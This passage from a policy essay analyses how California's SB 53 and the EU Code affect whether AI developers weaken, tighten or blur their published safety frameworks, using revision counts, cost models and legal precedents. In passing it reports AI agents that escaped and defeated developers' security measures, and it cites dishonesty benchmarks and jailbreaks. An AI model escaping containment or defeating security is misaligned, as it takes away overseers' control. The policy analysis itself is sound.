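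Meta soon needed its rule for high-risk models. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that tests without safeguards could not rule out high chemical and biological risk for either Muse Spark Contemplating or Muse Spark. In July, another model reached the high threshold before mitigation, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Meta released it after judging that safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta might have released the same models under the old framework, but it would have had to explain why it was releasing models in a category labeled "Do not release".

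Meta's case is more discouraging for supporters of the law than Anthropic's. Anthropic explained its change at length and faced sustained criticism, while Meta recorded its change in one line without giving a reason and faced almost no criticism. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's commitment was better known and its supporters expected more of the company. But a company planning its next revision could reasonably conclude that a short explanation is safer than a full one.

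### When an explanation makes weakening easier

An explanation can also make a weakening less damaging to a company by persuading people that it was justified, as happened when Williams and Freund changed their minds about Anthropic. This doesn't necessarily mean the law has failed, because some commitments turn out to be impossible or counterproductive, and a duty that deterred companies from correcting them would do harm. Ideally, having to explain a change would deter only companies that lacked a good reason. That requires companies to give reasons specific enough for outsiders to judge, which Meta did not do.

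A persuasive explanation may also help competitors justify weaker commitments of their own. Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, and any developer could use the same argument. Williams and Freund feared that other developers would cite the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

So far there is no good evidence that Anthropic's revision, which dropped its pause commitment, caused another company to weaken its framework. The clearest candidate is Meta, which replaced "Stop" with "Develop with mitigations" six weeks later. But Meta did not cite Anthropic, and six weeks is a short time to rewrite a 44-page document. xAI dropped its numerical limits in June, but its new language came from the EU Code. OpenAI still promises to halt development of "Critical" models, so Tech Newsday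 went too far in saying that no major lab had a binding public commitment to halt.

An earlier change is more suggestive. Williams and Freund note that the second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, broadened the conditions under which it could lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains a similar exception. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but both companies could also have taken the idea from METR, which had suggested such escape clauses in 2023.

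In one case, publicity and explanation also did less than a direct legal requirement. Press coverage in April 2025 did not lead OpenAI to restore manipulation to its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI brought the category back only in May 2026, in the separate document it wrote partly to meet the EU Code.

### Looking for weakenings that never happened

A company that decides against weakening a commitment leaves its framework unchanged, so outsiders don't see the decision. Counting the weakenings that companies published in 2026 therefore can't show how many the law prevented, though a few other kinds of evidence could help.

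Internal documents would be the most convincing evidence, for example if they showed that staff drafted a weaker commitment and withdrew it when a lawyer pointed out that they would have to justify the change. The Attorney General could obtain such drafts in an investigation, and researchers could interview the people who write frameworks. Karnofsky's recollection is evidence of this kind, but it comes from only one company and from someone with a stake in how people judge its policies.

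The timing of revisions offers a weaker test. If companies had dreaded explaining why they weakened their frameworks, they should have rushed to do it before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. There is little sign that they did. xAI revised its framework two days before that date and weakened only one commitment. Microsoft waited until February and Meta until April. They may not have been ready earlier, but serious worry about having to explain changes would have given them a strong reason to hurry.

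Anthropic has both a voluntary policy and a compliance framework. If a legal duty to explain changes deterred weakening, Anthropic should have loosened the policy more readily than the framework. Instead, changes to the framework have tended to follow changes to the policy within weeks, though nobody outside the company can tell how many of them weakened the framework without the withdrawn versions.

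Researchers could also compare developers just above SB 53's revenue threshold with those just below it, but too few developers are currently near the threshold for this to reveal much. Corporate governance codes, which let companies depart from a rule if they explain why, offer much larger samples.

The state could require developers to keep a confidential record of each material change they considered and rejected, with the reason. This would make it easier to find cases where having to explain a change deterred a developer from weakening its framework. SB 53 currently requires developers to keep records only of what they publish.

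## Whether legal force discourages tightening

The duties that may deter developers from weakening their frameworks may also deter developers from strengthening them. A company has a motive to promise less if it must keep every promise in its filed framework and publish a reason for withdrawing any of them.

Legal force could discourage tightening in two ways. *Chill* is reluctance to add or strengthen a commitment because it would become legally enforceable. *Freeze* is reluctance to change the filed text, whether to strengthen or weaken it.

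Suppose a developer already pays an outside laboratory to test each new model for help with biological weapons, and a manager suggests adding this to the filed framework. The company's lawyers point out that the laboratory might be fully booked before some future launch, and that skipping the test would then violate SB 53. The company keeps paying for the tests but, because of this chilling effect, leaves them out of the framework.

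In a hypothetical freeze, a framework names a hacking test that every recent model passes, so staff no longer learn anything from the result. They have a better test ready, but the company keeps running the old one because replacing it would probably be a material modification, critics might call the change a weakening, and lawyers would have to approve the wording.

If legal force discourages a company from adding tests to its framework, its models can be just as safe, provided it still runs those tests. But the company could cancel them before a rushed launch without breaking its framework or telling anyone. California would also learn less from its law, which Singer and colleagues see as a way to generate evidence for future policy.

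### Who makes the argument, and who rejects it

Few people seem to have argued publicly that SB 53 discourages developers from tightening their frameworks. Critics have more often complained that the law requires too little. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quotes Newsom himself as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that media backlash against public reports of safety incidents could lead developers to obscure important information and outside assessors to soften their conclusions. That argument concerns bad publicity rather than legal penalties, but a company that says more about safety exposes itself to a greater risk of either.

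Karnofsky has made a similar argument about Anthropic's voluntary policy. He thinks AI changes too fast for a company to be confident that a rigid promise will still be good in a few years. He does not consider it dishonorable to loosen a policy later, and wrote that if he did, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version. No law enforced that policy, so some of the reluctance to make promises would exist without SB 53.

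Anthropic's official position is more favorable to legal force. When it endorsed SB 53, it listed monetary penalties for breaking framework commitments among the bill's merits. If the law only formalizes existing practice, as the company said, making its promises enforceable should add little burden. But Anthropic kept its more experimental promises in a separate voluntary policy, as a company would if it worried that legal force discourages tighter commitments.

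OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. In August 2026 it became the first major AI lab to ask for changes to SB 53, according to Constantin. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI probably would not have asked for these additional duties if it feared legal duties in general.

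However, OpenAI asked for a rule that would also bind its competitors. It could have written the same monitoring duty into its own filed framework, and SB 53 would have made that duty enforceable against OpenAI alone. It has not published a revised framework. Reluctance to take on a legally enforceable duty would explain this, but so would slow drafting or a belief that every developer should follow the same rule.

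### What an extra promise costs

A simple model shows how large the chill could be. A developer adds a commitment if:

B > a × e × F + K

B is the developer's yearly benefit from making the promise, a is the chance that it breaks the promise by accident during the year, e is the chance that the authorities penalize the breach, and F is the fine. K covers all other expected costs, such as legal fees and bad publicity.

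A voluntary policy can bring more than good publicity. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's with making the company's models more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer dangerous requests. Many teams had to cooperate on this, and he thinks they did so partly because the company had publicly declared the goal.

The table shows the expected fine for a developer with $30 billion in worldwide turnover, calculated from each regime's maximum fine and illustrative probabilities.

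| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $900 million (3% of turnover) |
| Expected fine with a 5% chance of breach and a 50% chance of enforcement | $25,000 | $22.5 million |
| Expected fine with a 5% chance of breach and a 5% chance of enforcement | $2,500 | $2.25 million |

The chance of breach depends on the promise, and 5% may be too low for some. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. A 50% chance of enforcement is probably too high. The same report notes that outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because public information is scarce and no standard external audits exist. No developer is known to have paid a penalty under either regime.

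California's fine is too small to explain much reluctance to tighten a framework. Even the higher figure of $25,000 is 0.005% of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 requires to have a framework. If the promise covered ten releases a year and a court counted each missed test separately, the expected fine would be only $250,000.

If California's law seriously discourages companies from tightening their frameworks, it must therefore do so through K. A company accused of breaking its framework might have to answer a subpoena, hand over internal messages and defend itself in the press, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. If an investigation cost $5 million in fees and staff time, even a 2% chance of one each year would add $100,000 to the expected yearly cost, four times the higher expected fine.

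Making a commitment can also make regulation more likely. Stelling and colleagues point out that some companies' detailed thresholds and third-party audits are evidence against the claim that such commitments are impractical or premature. A developer that wants to avoid a legal duty to hire auditors may therefore prefer not to hire them voluntarily.

In Europe, the fine alone could discourage a company from making a promise, but the expected cost of $22.5 million is close to a worst case. It is based on the Commission finding the company at least negligent and imposing the maximum fine for one accidental lapse. If the fine were 1% of the maximum, the expected cost would fall to $225,000. Breaking an optional promise also isn't automatically a breach of the AI Act, because the company may have dealt with the risk in another way.

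Leaving a safeguard out is also risky in Europe, because the AI Office could ask why a framework presented as state of the art omits it. European law would therefore discourage companies from adding safeguards only if they fear an unusually harsh fine more than criticism of an inadequate framework. That fear is plausible while nobody knows how the Commission will treat its first cases.

### The later cost of withdrawing a promise

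A developer must also consider whether it will want to drop the promise later. Let w be the chance that it will, and D the cost of having to explain the withdrawal publicly. The condition becomes:

B > a × e × F + K + w × D

If a company sees a 20% chance that it will want to withdraw a tighter commitment, and expects explaining the withdrawal to cost it $2 million in lost goodwill, the expected cost of tightening rises by $400,000. That is 16 times the higher expected fine in California.

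Companies can have good reasons to change their commitments. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on preventing the theft of model weights led it to neglect less exciting security work that would have protected against more kinds of attack. If a company reached that conclusion about a filed commitment, it would have to keep spending on the wrong measure or explain publicly why it was doing less of it.

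The burden of explaining, D, also deters a company from loosening its existing commitments. It is therefore hard to argue that the duty to explain is too weak to stop companies from loosening commitments but strong enough to discourage new ones. If a company can replace "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" and attract almost no criticism, as Meta did, then D is small and the duty has little effect on either.

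When D is large, it should deter companies from weakening commitments more than from adding them. A company that weakens a commitment has to explain itself now, while one that adds a commitment may have to do so later. If the chance of withdrawal, w, is 20%, the deterrent to weakening is five times as strong as the deterrent to adding. Someone who expects most new commitments to turn out badly would put w much higher, which would make the difference smaller.

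### Revisions since the laws took effect

Anthropic's record is evidence that legal force does not stop companies from revising their frameworks. The company issued its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and had revised it three times by late July 2026, about once every ten weeks, although SB 53 requires only an annual review.

The version dates in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) show that Anthropic revised this voluntary policy three times in the 27 months before its compliance framework appeared and five times in the seven months afterward. The enforceable framework has changed less often than the voluntary policy over those seven months, but much more often than the voluntary policy did before then.

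These revisions don't show that Anthropic was willing to tighten the compliance framework, because a company could revise a document constantly and still avoid new optional promises. The changelog rarely records whether a change tightened or loosened the framework. The clearest addition, risk tiers for harmful manipulation, concerns a risk that the EU Code already required Anthropic to consider.

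Other companies may be slower. OpenAI has not revised its filed framework since May 2026, despite the attack on Hugging Face in July. Its update procedure is fairly demanding, since the legal department oversees every update and material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. But half a year without a revision is too short to show that OpenAI has stopped revising its framework.

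Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because its agents had escaped. If OpenAI puts the new safeguards in its voluntary Preparedness Framework but not in the one it files by law, that will be some evidence that legal force discourages companies from tightening their frameworks.

The best evidence on whether legal force discourages other developers from tightening their frameworks comes from Zhu's counts of the changes they made in 2026. The table includes Anthropic's voluntary policy for comparison and leaves out Naver, which SB 53 may not cover. The "weakened" column includes commitments that the developer removed or moved elsewhere.

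| New version | Weakened | Tightened | Added | Is this the filed framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February | 9 | 4 | 8 | Probably: the changelog cites SB 53 |
| Meta 2, April | 11 | 13 | 57 | Probably: the scope follows SB 53, but Meta doesn't say so |
| DeepMind 3.1, April | 6 | 10 | 11 | Possibly: it is Google's only public framework |
| xAI, June | 24 | 10 | 10 | Unclear: it cites the EU Code but not SB 53 |
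| Anthropic's voluntary policy 3.0, February | 56 | 4 | 26 | No |

Microsoft, Meta, DeepMind and xAI together made 173 material changes, of which 123 (71%) were additions or tightenings. Without Meta, the share was 58%. In the six pre-2026 revisions that Zhu traced, it was 43%. The share was lowest, at 35%, in Anthropic's voluntary policy, to which SB 53's duty to comply doesn't apply.

These figures make it unlikely that legal force strongly discouraged tightening. The comparison can't show that the laws encouraged it, because the groups contain different companies and Anthropic's rewrite was exceptional.

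Zhu's totals don't rule out a milder chilling effect on voluntary promises, because they don't separate these from promises the laws require. For example, Meta now promises to publish a justification with each update, which SB 53 requires anyway, and xAI's promise of a yearly risk assessment also follows from its legal obligations.

The totals also don't measure how firm the new commitments are. Because Zhu counts even "may" statements, a framework could gain many commitments that would be almost impossible to break. Some of Meta's new wording is firm, such as its statement that it "will not" release a model that tests suggest is high-risk unless it has "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks. But the change that added this statement also removed "Do not release", and Zhu counts that change as a weakening overall.

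Developers also did little to advertise their additions. Across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, they did not clearly identify 94 of 151 additions (62%). A company that added promises to impress the public would presumably mention them. The omissions look more like the result of developers checking their frameworks against legal requirements, although careless changelogs could also explain them.

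Zhu has released the text of every coded commitment. Researchers could use it to sort the 2026 additions by whether a law required them and how strongly the company worded them. That would be a much better test than the totals of whether legal force discourages companies from tightening their frameworks.

### Precautions that developers take but do not promise

If legal force discourages companies from tightening their frameworks, they should be doing more in practice than they promise in writing. There are several such gaps, but it is difficult to attribute them to the law.

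For example, OpenAI writes in its filed framework that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. This precaution is valuable because tests for dangerous abilities are often inconclusive. But OpenAI doesn't say that it will continue, so the Attorney General would have trouble identifying a broken commitment if the company stopped. Changing "have treated" to "will treat" would have solved that problem.

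OpenAI is similarly cautious about outside experts. It says it takes third-party evaluations into account when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, but elsewhere promises only that it "may" seek such input. SB 53 can't be the original reason for this reluctance, because OpenAI had already replaced a firmer promise of outside access with a discretionary one in April 2025, when the act was still a bill.

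Anthropic's approach to outside review most resembles the invented laboratory case. When it rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026, an outside review of its current Risk Report was already under way, and it wanted such reviews to become regular, but it committed to them only for much more capable models. Karnofsky explained that suitable reviewers were hard to find, partly because many candidates had social ties to Anthropic's staff or might hope for donations from them. He also worried that the company would have little recourse if a reviewer treated it unfairly. Because the policy was voluntary, legal penalties played no part in the decision.

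Anthropic's redlines show why a company might prefer to follow a practice without promising to. Anthropic has published redlines for five of the eight revisions to its voluntary policy, but not for the complete rewrite of February 2026. If it had promised in a filed framework to publish a redline for every revision, it would have broken the law by skipping that one.

Researchers could attribute a gap to legal force only if they found a case where a company wanted to make a promise but left it out because SB 53 would have made it binding. Drafts and legal advice might include evidence of such cases, but companies rarely publish either.

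### How to make promises less risky

Legislators could protect commitments that go beyond the legal minimum. Developers would mark these commitments as additional, and the state would not penalize a breach that they promptly disclosed. But SB 53 sets almost no minimum, so nearly every specific commitment would qualify. A developer could mark its whole testing program as additional and escape most of the duty to comply. The idea would work better in Europe, where the EU Code specifies much more of what a framework must contain.

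A good-faith defence would be narrower. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that the act already has an exception to its ban on misleading statements. Legislators could add a similar exception for broken commitments. A company that had booked the laboratory, lost its slot through no fault of its own and reported the missed test would then owe no penalty.

But the company would control most of the evidence about its own good faith, and a manager who never asked whether the test had happened might qualify for the defence. Requiring the company to prove that it took reasonable care would help. Even so, the defence would remove only the fine. The company would still face the investigation and the bad publicity, which in California would each do it more harm than the fine.

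Anthropic's proposal for a federal law suggests another way to limit liability. Its summary says it should be illegal for a lab to lie about complying with its framework, but doesn't mention a penalty for failing to comply. Under a law limited to lying, a developer could add ambitious promises to its framework without being penalized for falling short, as long as it admitted doing so. It could also launch a model without an inconvenient safeguard if it disclosed the omission. Such a law would lack the main thing SB 53 added to existing rules against deception, a penalty for failing to follow the framework.

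Trial periods would suit commitments that nobody yet knows how to keep, such as outside review of a developer's risk assessments. A developer could publish a new commitment as a trial and report how well it complied. After a year, the commitment would become enforceable unless the developer withdrew it and explained why.

However, a developer might release several models in the year before its commitment became binding. It could also withdraw the commitment in the eleventh month and reintroduce it with slightly different wording. To prevent such restarts, the law would have to limit each subject to one trial. It would also have to exclude commitments that replace existing ones, or companies could use trials to suspend commitments that already bind them.

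Developers can reduce the risk of an accidental breach without waiting for a new law. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the EU Code requires independent external evaluations, at least where signatories can find qualified assessors. A company could write a similar exception into its own framework, promising an outside test of every model unless no qualified laboratory is available. The company would decide which laboratories were qualified, so it might come to use the exception routinely. It could guard against that by also promising to announce each use, so that outsiders could count the models it launched without a test.

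## Whether developers write thinner frameworks because they must obey them

A developer worried about legal liability can include a promise in its filed framework, rather than leave it out, but word it so loosely that the company could hardly break it. Chill would lead a developer to omit a promise of outside laboratory tests altogether. A developer writing a thin baseline would mention the laboratory but say only that the company consults outside experts "as appropriate". A thin framework can cover all ten of SB 53's topics at great length while each sentence requires very little of the developer.

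The Attorney General judges a breach by the wording of the developer's own framework, so a developer can make itself harder to sue by writing a less precise one. OpenAI had a defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute only because its framework was arguably ambiguous.

### A number and a judgment

Suppose two companies test their models with the same 500 questions about making dangerous viruses. One makes a numerical commitment not to release a model that answers more than 10 of them. The other makes a qualitative commitment not to release a model unless the company has determined that the model's biological risk is acceptable. The table shows what the Attorney General could prove under each commitment.

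| What the company did | Numerical commitment | Qualitative commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Released a model that answered 15 questions | A breach, which the test record and release date would prove | Probably no breach, if staff recorded a judgment that a reasonable person could have made |
| Released a model without running the test | Hard to prove, because the commitment limits the answers but doesn't require a test | A breach if nobody made a determination, but the company could say it relied on other evidence |
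| Released a model that answered five questions, although staff knew a simple trick that made it answer all 500 | Probably no breach | Possibly a breach, because the company would struggle to justify calling that risk acceptable |

The last row complicates the argument for vagueness. A company that stays below its published limit has a strong defence even if its model is dangerous, while a company that promised to keep risk acceptable has to defend its judgment that the risk was acceptable. A lawyer might therefore prefer a numerical limit if the company was confident of meeting it.

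Chance makes that confidence harder to get. A model that would answer 1.5% of all such questions should answer 7 or 8 out of 500 on average, but it would answer more than 10 in about one of every seven random sets of 500. The company would then have to delay its launch, or test again if its framework allowed that. It could avoid most of this risk by publishing a limit of 25 and working to a limit of 10 internally. Making frameworks legally binding can therefore lead companies to set generous limits as well as use vague wording, though outsiders can at least see that a limit is generous.

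### Why xAI might have dropped its limit

In June 2026, xAI made almost exactly this switch, replacing its December framework's 50% limit on dishonesty on the MASK benchmark with a judgment about acceptable risk. Releasing a model that scored 60% would have been strong evidence of a breach under the December version, but under the June version the Attorney General would have to challenge the company's judgment.

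It isn't obvious that xAI was afraid of breaching its limit. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published 12 weeks before the change, reports a dishonesty rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4. That was comfortably within the limit. xAI had also kept the limit in its December revision, two days before SB 53 took effect, although that would have been the natural time to remove it on legal advice. But that revision looks hurried, so the lawyers may not have considered the limit by then.

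Some signs point to a legal motive for thinner frameworks. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* noted that xAI had discounted Grok Code Fast 1's MASK result, even though the threshold was unconditional. xAI drew only some criticism for ignoring the threshold in 2025, but doing the same in 2026 could have violated SB 53.

The limit was also poorly suited to xAI's newer products. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several agents working together, and xAI gave no MASK result for the multi-agent version because the test interfered with the instructions to each agent. The December limit applied to "system deployment" without distinguishing between the two versions. xAI could have argued that one result covered both, since they use the same model, but it doesn't need to make that argument under a qualitative test.

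The December text was less strict than its numbers suggest, however. It said that the benefits of a particular type of release might conceivably outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. If an investigator had found a failed test, xAI might have cited that sentence in its defence. xAI removed both the sentence and its number in the June revision, which calls its evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use".

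Other wording also became weaker in some places and firmer in others. In June, xAI added "as appropriate" to its promise to build safety training, system prompts and filters into its models. But it now states that it "utilizes" a set of benchmarks for loss of control, where before it listed benchmarks it "may use". It also added that it based its security standards on a named NIST publication and supports them with SOC 2 Type II evaluations, which an investigator could check easily.

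xAI thus became more exact about security audits and less exact about test scores. OpenAI's filed framework has a similar mixture of precise security certificates and "holistic" judgments about models. A company that feared accidental breaches would write this way, because it can control whether it hires an auditor but can't be sure how its next model will score. It would also write this way if audits were simply better established than tests of dishonesty.

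The EU Code's acceptance test is probably the main reason for xAI's change, but the Code also requires measurable risk tiers. xAI says in the June text that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but lists none. It may have sent them to the AI Office in a fuller document. If so, xAI still has numerical limits, but the public can't read them and California probably couldn't enforce them.

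### Frameworks were vague before the law

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Their scores are a useful baseline because they predate SB 53 taking effect. They published each of the 780 scores with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers call this the peer ceiling and use it to show what was already feasible.

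| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Much of the problem was imprecision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warned could let the whole industry lower its standards. They concluded that the frameworks were better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold companies to account.

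SB 53 can't have caused much of this vagueness, since most of the frameworks predate it. DeepMind's deletion of "2x" from a threshold also came a week before Newsom signed the act. Scientific uncertainty, fear of embarrassment and ordinary corporate caution were enough to make companies write vaguely. Zhu found that developers repeatedly removed numbers when they revised their triggers and thresholds, but some of these revisions came before the act took effect and others came after.

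The scores also don't rule out that the law has an effect. It could make already vague documents vaguer, or stop them from improving as the science does. Researchers could test this by applying the same 65 criteria to documents that companies have filed since January 2026. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents would be especially informative because each company has both a filed framework and a voluntary policy. If legal force makes companies write thinner frameworks, the filed framework should be vaguer than the voluntary policy wherever the two cover the same subject.

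Such a comparison would have to look at the frameworks' wording as well as their total scores, because the criteria measure whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. The researchers also acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment. A company could gain points for a detailed promise that it didn't keep. Zhu adds that graders should name the version they scored and score the framework again after each revision.

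### What happened to privacy policies

Companies have had a legal duty to obey their own privacy policies for much longer. Since 2004, the California Online Privacy Protection Act has required commercial websites to post a privacy policy if they collect personal information from Californians. A website operator violates the act if it departs from its policy knowingly, or negligently and materially. SB 53 is similar, except that the Attorney General doesn't have to prove negligence.

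If that kind of duty makes companies write thinly, privacy policies should have become less informative. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021), which Zhu calls the closest precedent for the study of safety frameworks, examined more than a million policies from over 130,000 websites. Over twenty years, the policies doubled in length and their median reading level rose by a full school grade, yet they consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies.

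This is weak evidence that legal liability was responsible. Websites also collected far more data by the end of the period, so their policies had more to describe. There was no comparable group of websites that could freely ignore their policies, and length and reading difficulty are only rough signs of vagueness.

*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) came closer to measuring precision. It compared 6,278 privacy policies from before and after the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018. That law told companies what to disclose, as well as holding them to their own words. The policies became considerably longer and covered more of what companies did with data. They also became more specific on average, although some covered more in less specific wording.

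The European result suggests that requiring certain content can at least partly overcome the incentive to write vaguely. This is more encouraging for the EU Code than for SB 53, because a company can cover SB 53's required topics in very general terms. The comparison is imperfect because hardly anyone reads privacy policies, whereas a few specialists read every safety framework. Those readers should make vague wording riskier for AI developers than it was for websites.

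### Reasons to write more than the minimum

The EU Code creates the strongest legal pressure toward detail, because the AI Office can object to a vague answer. But following the Code's outline doesn't guarantee a good framework. METR (2025) based its template for developers mainly on the Code, but warns that it doesn't believe the text is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

Outside graders also put some pressure on developers. Stelling and colleagues cite research showing that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their relationship with regulators. Their study also gives companies specific wording to copy from competitors. Businesses that build products on a model also want to know what risks they might inherit, and they learn more from a precise framework.

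Staff also have practical reasons to want clear rules. An engineer can build a test around a limit of 10 answers out of 500, but if the rule only says "acceptable", staff have to argue about what that means in launch week, when the pressure to release is greatest. But the company could keep the exact limit in an internal manual, so this is a stronger reason to set a number than to publish it.

These pressures seem to have had some effect on how much companies promise. Meta made 57 additions to its framework in April 2026, which would be hard to explain if legally binding frameworks led every developer to cut its own to the minimum, though the count is weak evidence of how precise the additions are.

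### California's plan for minimum standards

A legal minimum would reduce the benefit of vague wording, because a company could break the law even if it had fully followed its own framework. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that California doesn't have a legal minimum yet.

Newsom began working to change this in September 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed several incidents in which AI agents had defeated their developers' security measures. It asked state agencies for recommendations within two months, and the agencies consulted outside experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

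The resulting plan came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the plan recommends that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would have to undergo independent safety testing and verification during training, development and deployment. They would also need verified protocols for containing and shutting down dangerous models.

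Independent testing could matter as much as the standards. A developer that promises only "acceptable" risk can currently rely on its own tests and judgment. If an outside tester had to verify the result, the developer would at least have to explain to the tester what it meant by "acceptable".

California has passed two laws that could supply the testers, though neither requires a developer to hire one. Moses explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organizations, with criteria for approving them due in May 2027. AB 1405 sets up a mandatory registry for AI auditors starting in 2029.

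The plan has no legal force until the legislature acts. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue legislation quickly after taking office in January. California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028. An urgent bill could apply sooner, but would need a two-thirds majority. The US Justice Department might challenge the law, since it has a task force that targets state AI laws.

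At least one other proposal would shift rule-making away from developers. A measure that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January would create an independent California AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate frontier AI companies. ARI makes the underlying argument at the federal level. It accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but thinks companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write their own rules.

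Some developers might welcome a shared minimum. A company that publishes an exact limit now takes on a risk that its vaguer competitors avoid, and a common standard would remove that disadvantage. This explanation fits OpenAI's request in August that California expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### The case against fixed minimums

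Fixed standards can go out of date before they take effect. According to xAI, Grok 4.20 scored 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory knowledge, against a human baseline of 22%. A law that had set the danger line at human performance would now require treating the model as dangerous. xAI released it with filters for restricted biological and chemical questions, and argued that the baseline probably understates what experts know in their own specialties. Legislators are poorly placed to judge whether xAI is right, and they would have to make a similar judgment for each new test.

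A bad standard could also do harm. If California had copied xAI's limit on the MASK test into law, developers would have had to meet a limit that critics considered irrelevant and far too lax. They could have trained their models to do well on that one test and then told the public they met the state's safety standard. Companies tend to treat a minimum as a target, as Microsoft did when it replaced its six-monthly reviews with the yearly ones the law required.

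Singer and colleagues' Carnegie study calls the choice between acting too early and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53's transparency duties as a way to start regulating without freezing the technology. Politics also limits how strict a law can be. CSIS found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that reflect existing industry practice had become law. A minimum that could pass might therefore improve the weakest frameworks but leave the best ones unchanged.

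These are better arguments against writing particular test scores into a statute than against having any minimum. A legislature could require outside testing before release and let a regulator update the methods every year, so the requirement wouldn't become obsolete when a benchmark did.

California could also require precise thresholds without setting the numbers itself. Singer and colleagues say that early choices, including how detailed frameworks should be, will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The state could require developers to choose a measurable condition, a testing method and a margin for error for every threshold. When a test stopped being useful, the developer could replace it and publish its reasons, as SB 53 already provides.

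Some developers would choose limits that are easy to meet. Even then, outsiders could compare a limit of 10 answers with a competitor's limit of 25, which they can't do when both frameworks say "acceptable", and they could ask why a company tolerates a 50% dishonesty rate.

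## What securities disclosure law suggests

People who want to know how SB 53 might work usually compare it with American securities law, which also regulates mainly by requiring companies to tell the truth. A company may sell shares in a bad business if it describes the business accurately. SB 53 similarly allows a weak framework if the developer publishes it, follows it and doesn't mislead anyone about it.

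Securities law has existed since the 1930s and covers thousands of companies, so courts have decided questions that nobody has yet litigated under SB 53, and researchers have had enough cases to measure how companies respond to disclosure rules. California judges don't have to follow securities decisions when interpreting SB 53, but lawyers on both sides will probably cite those decisions because the act uses words such as "material" and "misleading".

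### Materiality

A company commits securities fraud only if its false statement or omission is material. The Supreme Court defined the term in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), a dispute about what a company told shareholders before they voted on a takeover. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test, partly because it feared companies would bury shareholders in trivial details.

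In Basic v. Levinson (1988), a company had denied holding merger talks that were under way. The talks might have come to nothing, so the Court said that materiality depends on both how likely an event is and how large its effect on the company would be. A 10% chance of a merger that would double the share price is probably material, but a 10% chance of one that would raise it by 1% probably isn't.

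SB 53's counterpart to materiality in securities law is the term "material modification", which it doesn't define. Asking whether an informed reader would care about a change is close to the TSC test. Basic, which considers both the probability of an event and its magnitude, would help with safeguards against rare disasters. Suppose a developer deletes a safeguard, which raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar accident by one in a thousand. The accident will probably never happen, but the deletion adds 0.001 × $1 billion, or $1 million, in expected damage each year. On that reasoning the deletion is material, even if it removes only a few words.

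In practice nobody knows these probabilities well, and safety frameworks have no rule of thumb to start from like the one accountants use. Accountants treat an error of less than 5% of profit as probably immaterial, although the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned in 1999 against relying on that threshold alone.

A developer that wanted to say little could also use the "total mix" to argue that leaving a change out of its explanation hid nothing, because the new text was already public. That argument is much weaker if the developer has taken the old version offline.

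### Protection for predictions

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" for companies' forward-looking statements, which include management's plans as well as its forecasts. A shareholder who sues over such a statement loses if the company labelled it as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. The shareholder also loses if they cannot prove that the company knew the statement was false.

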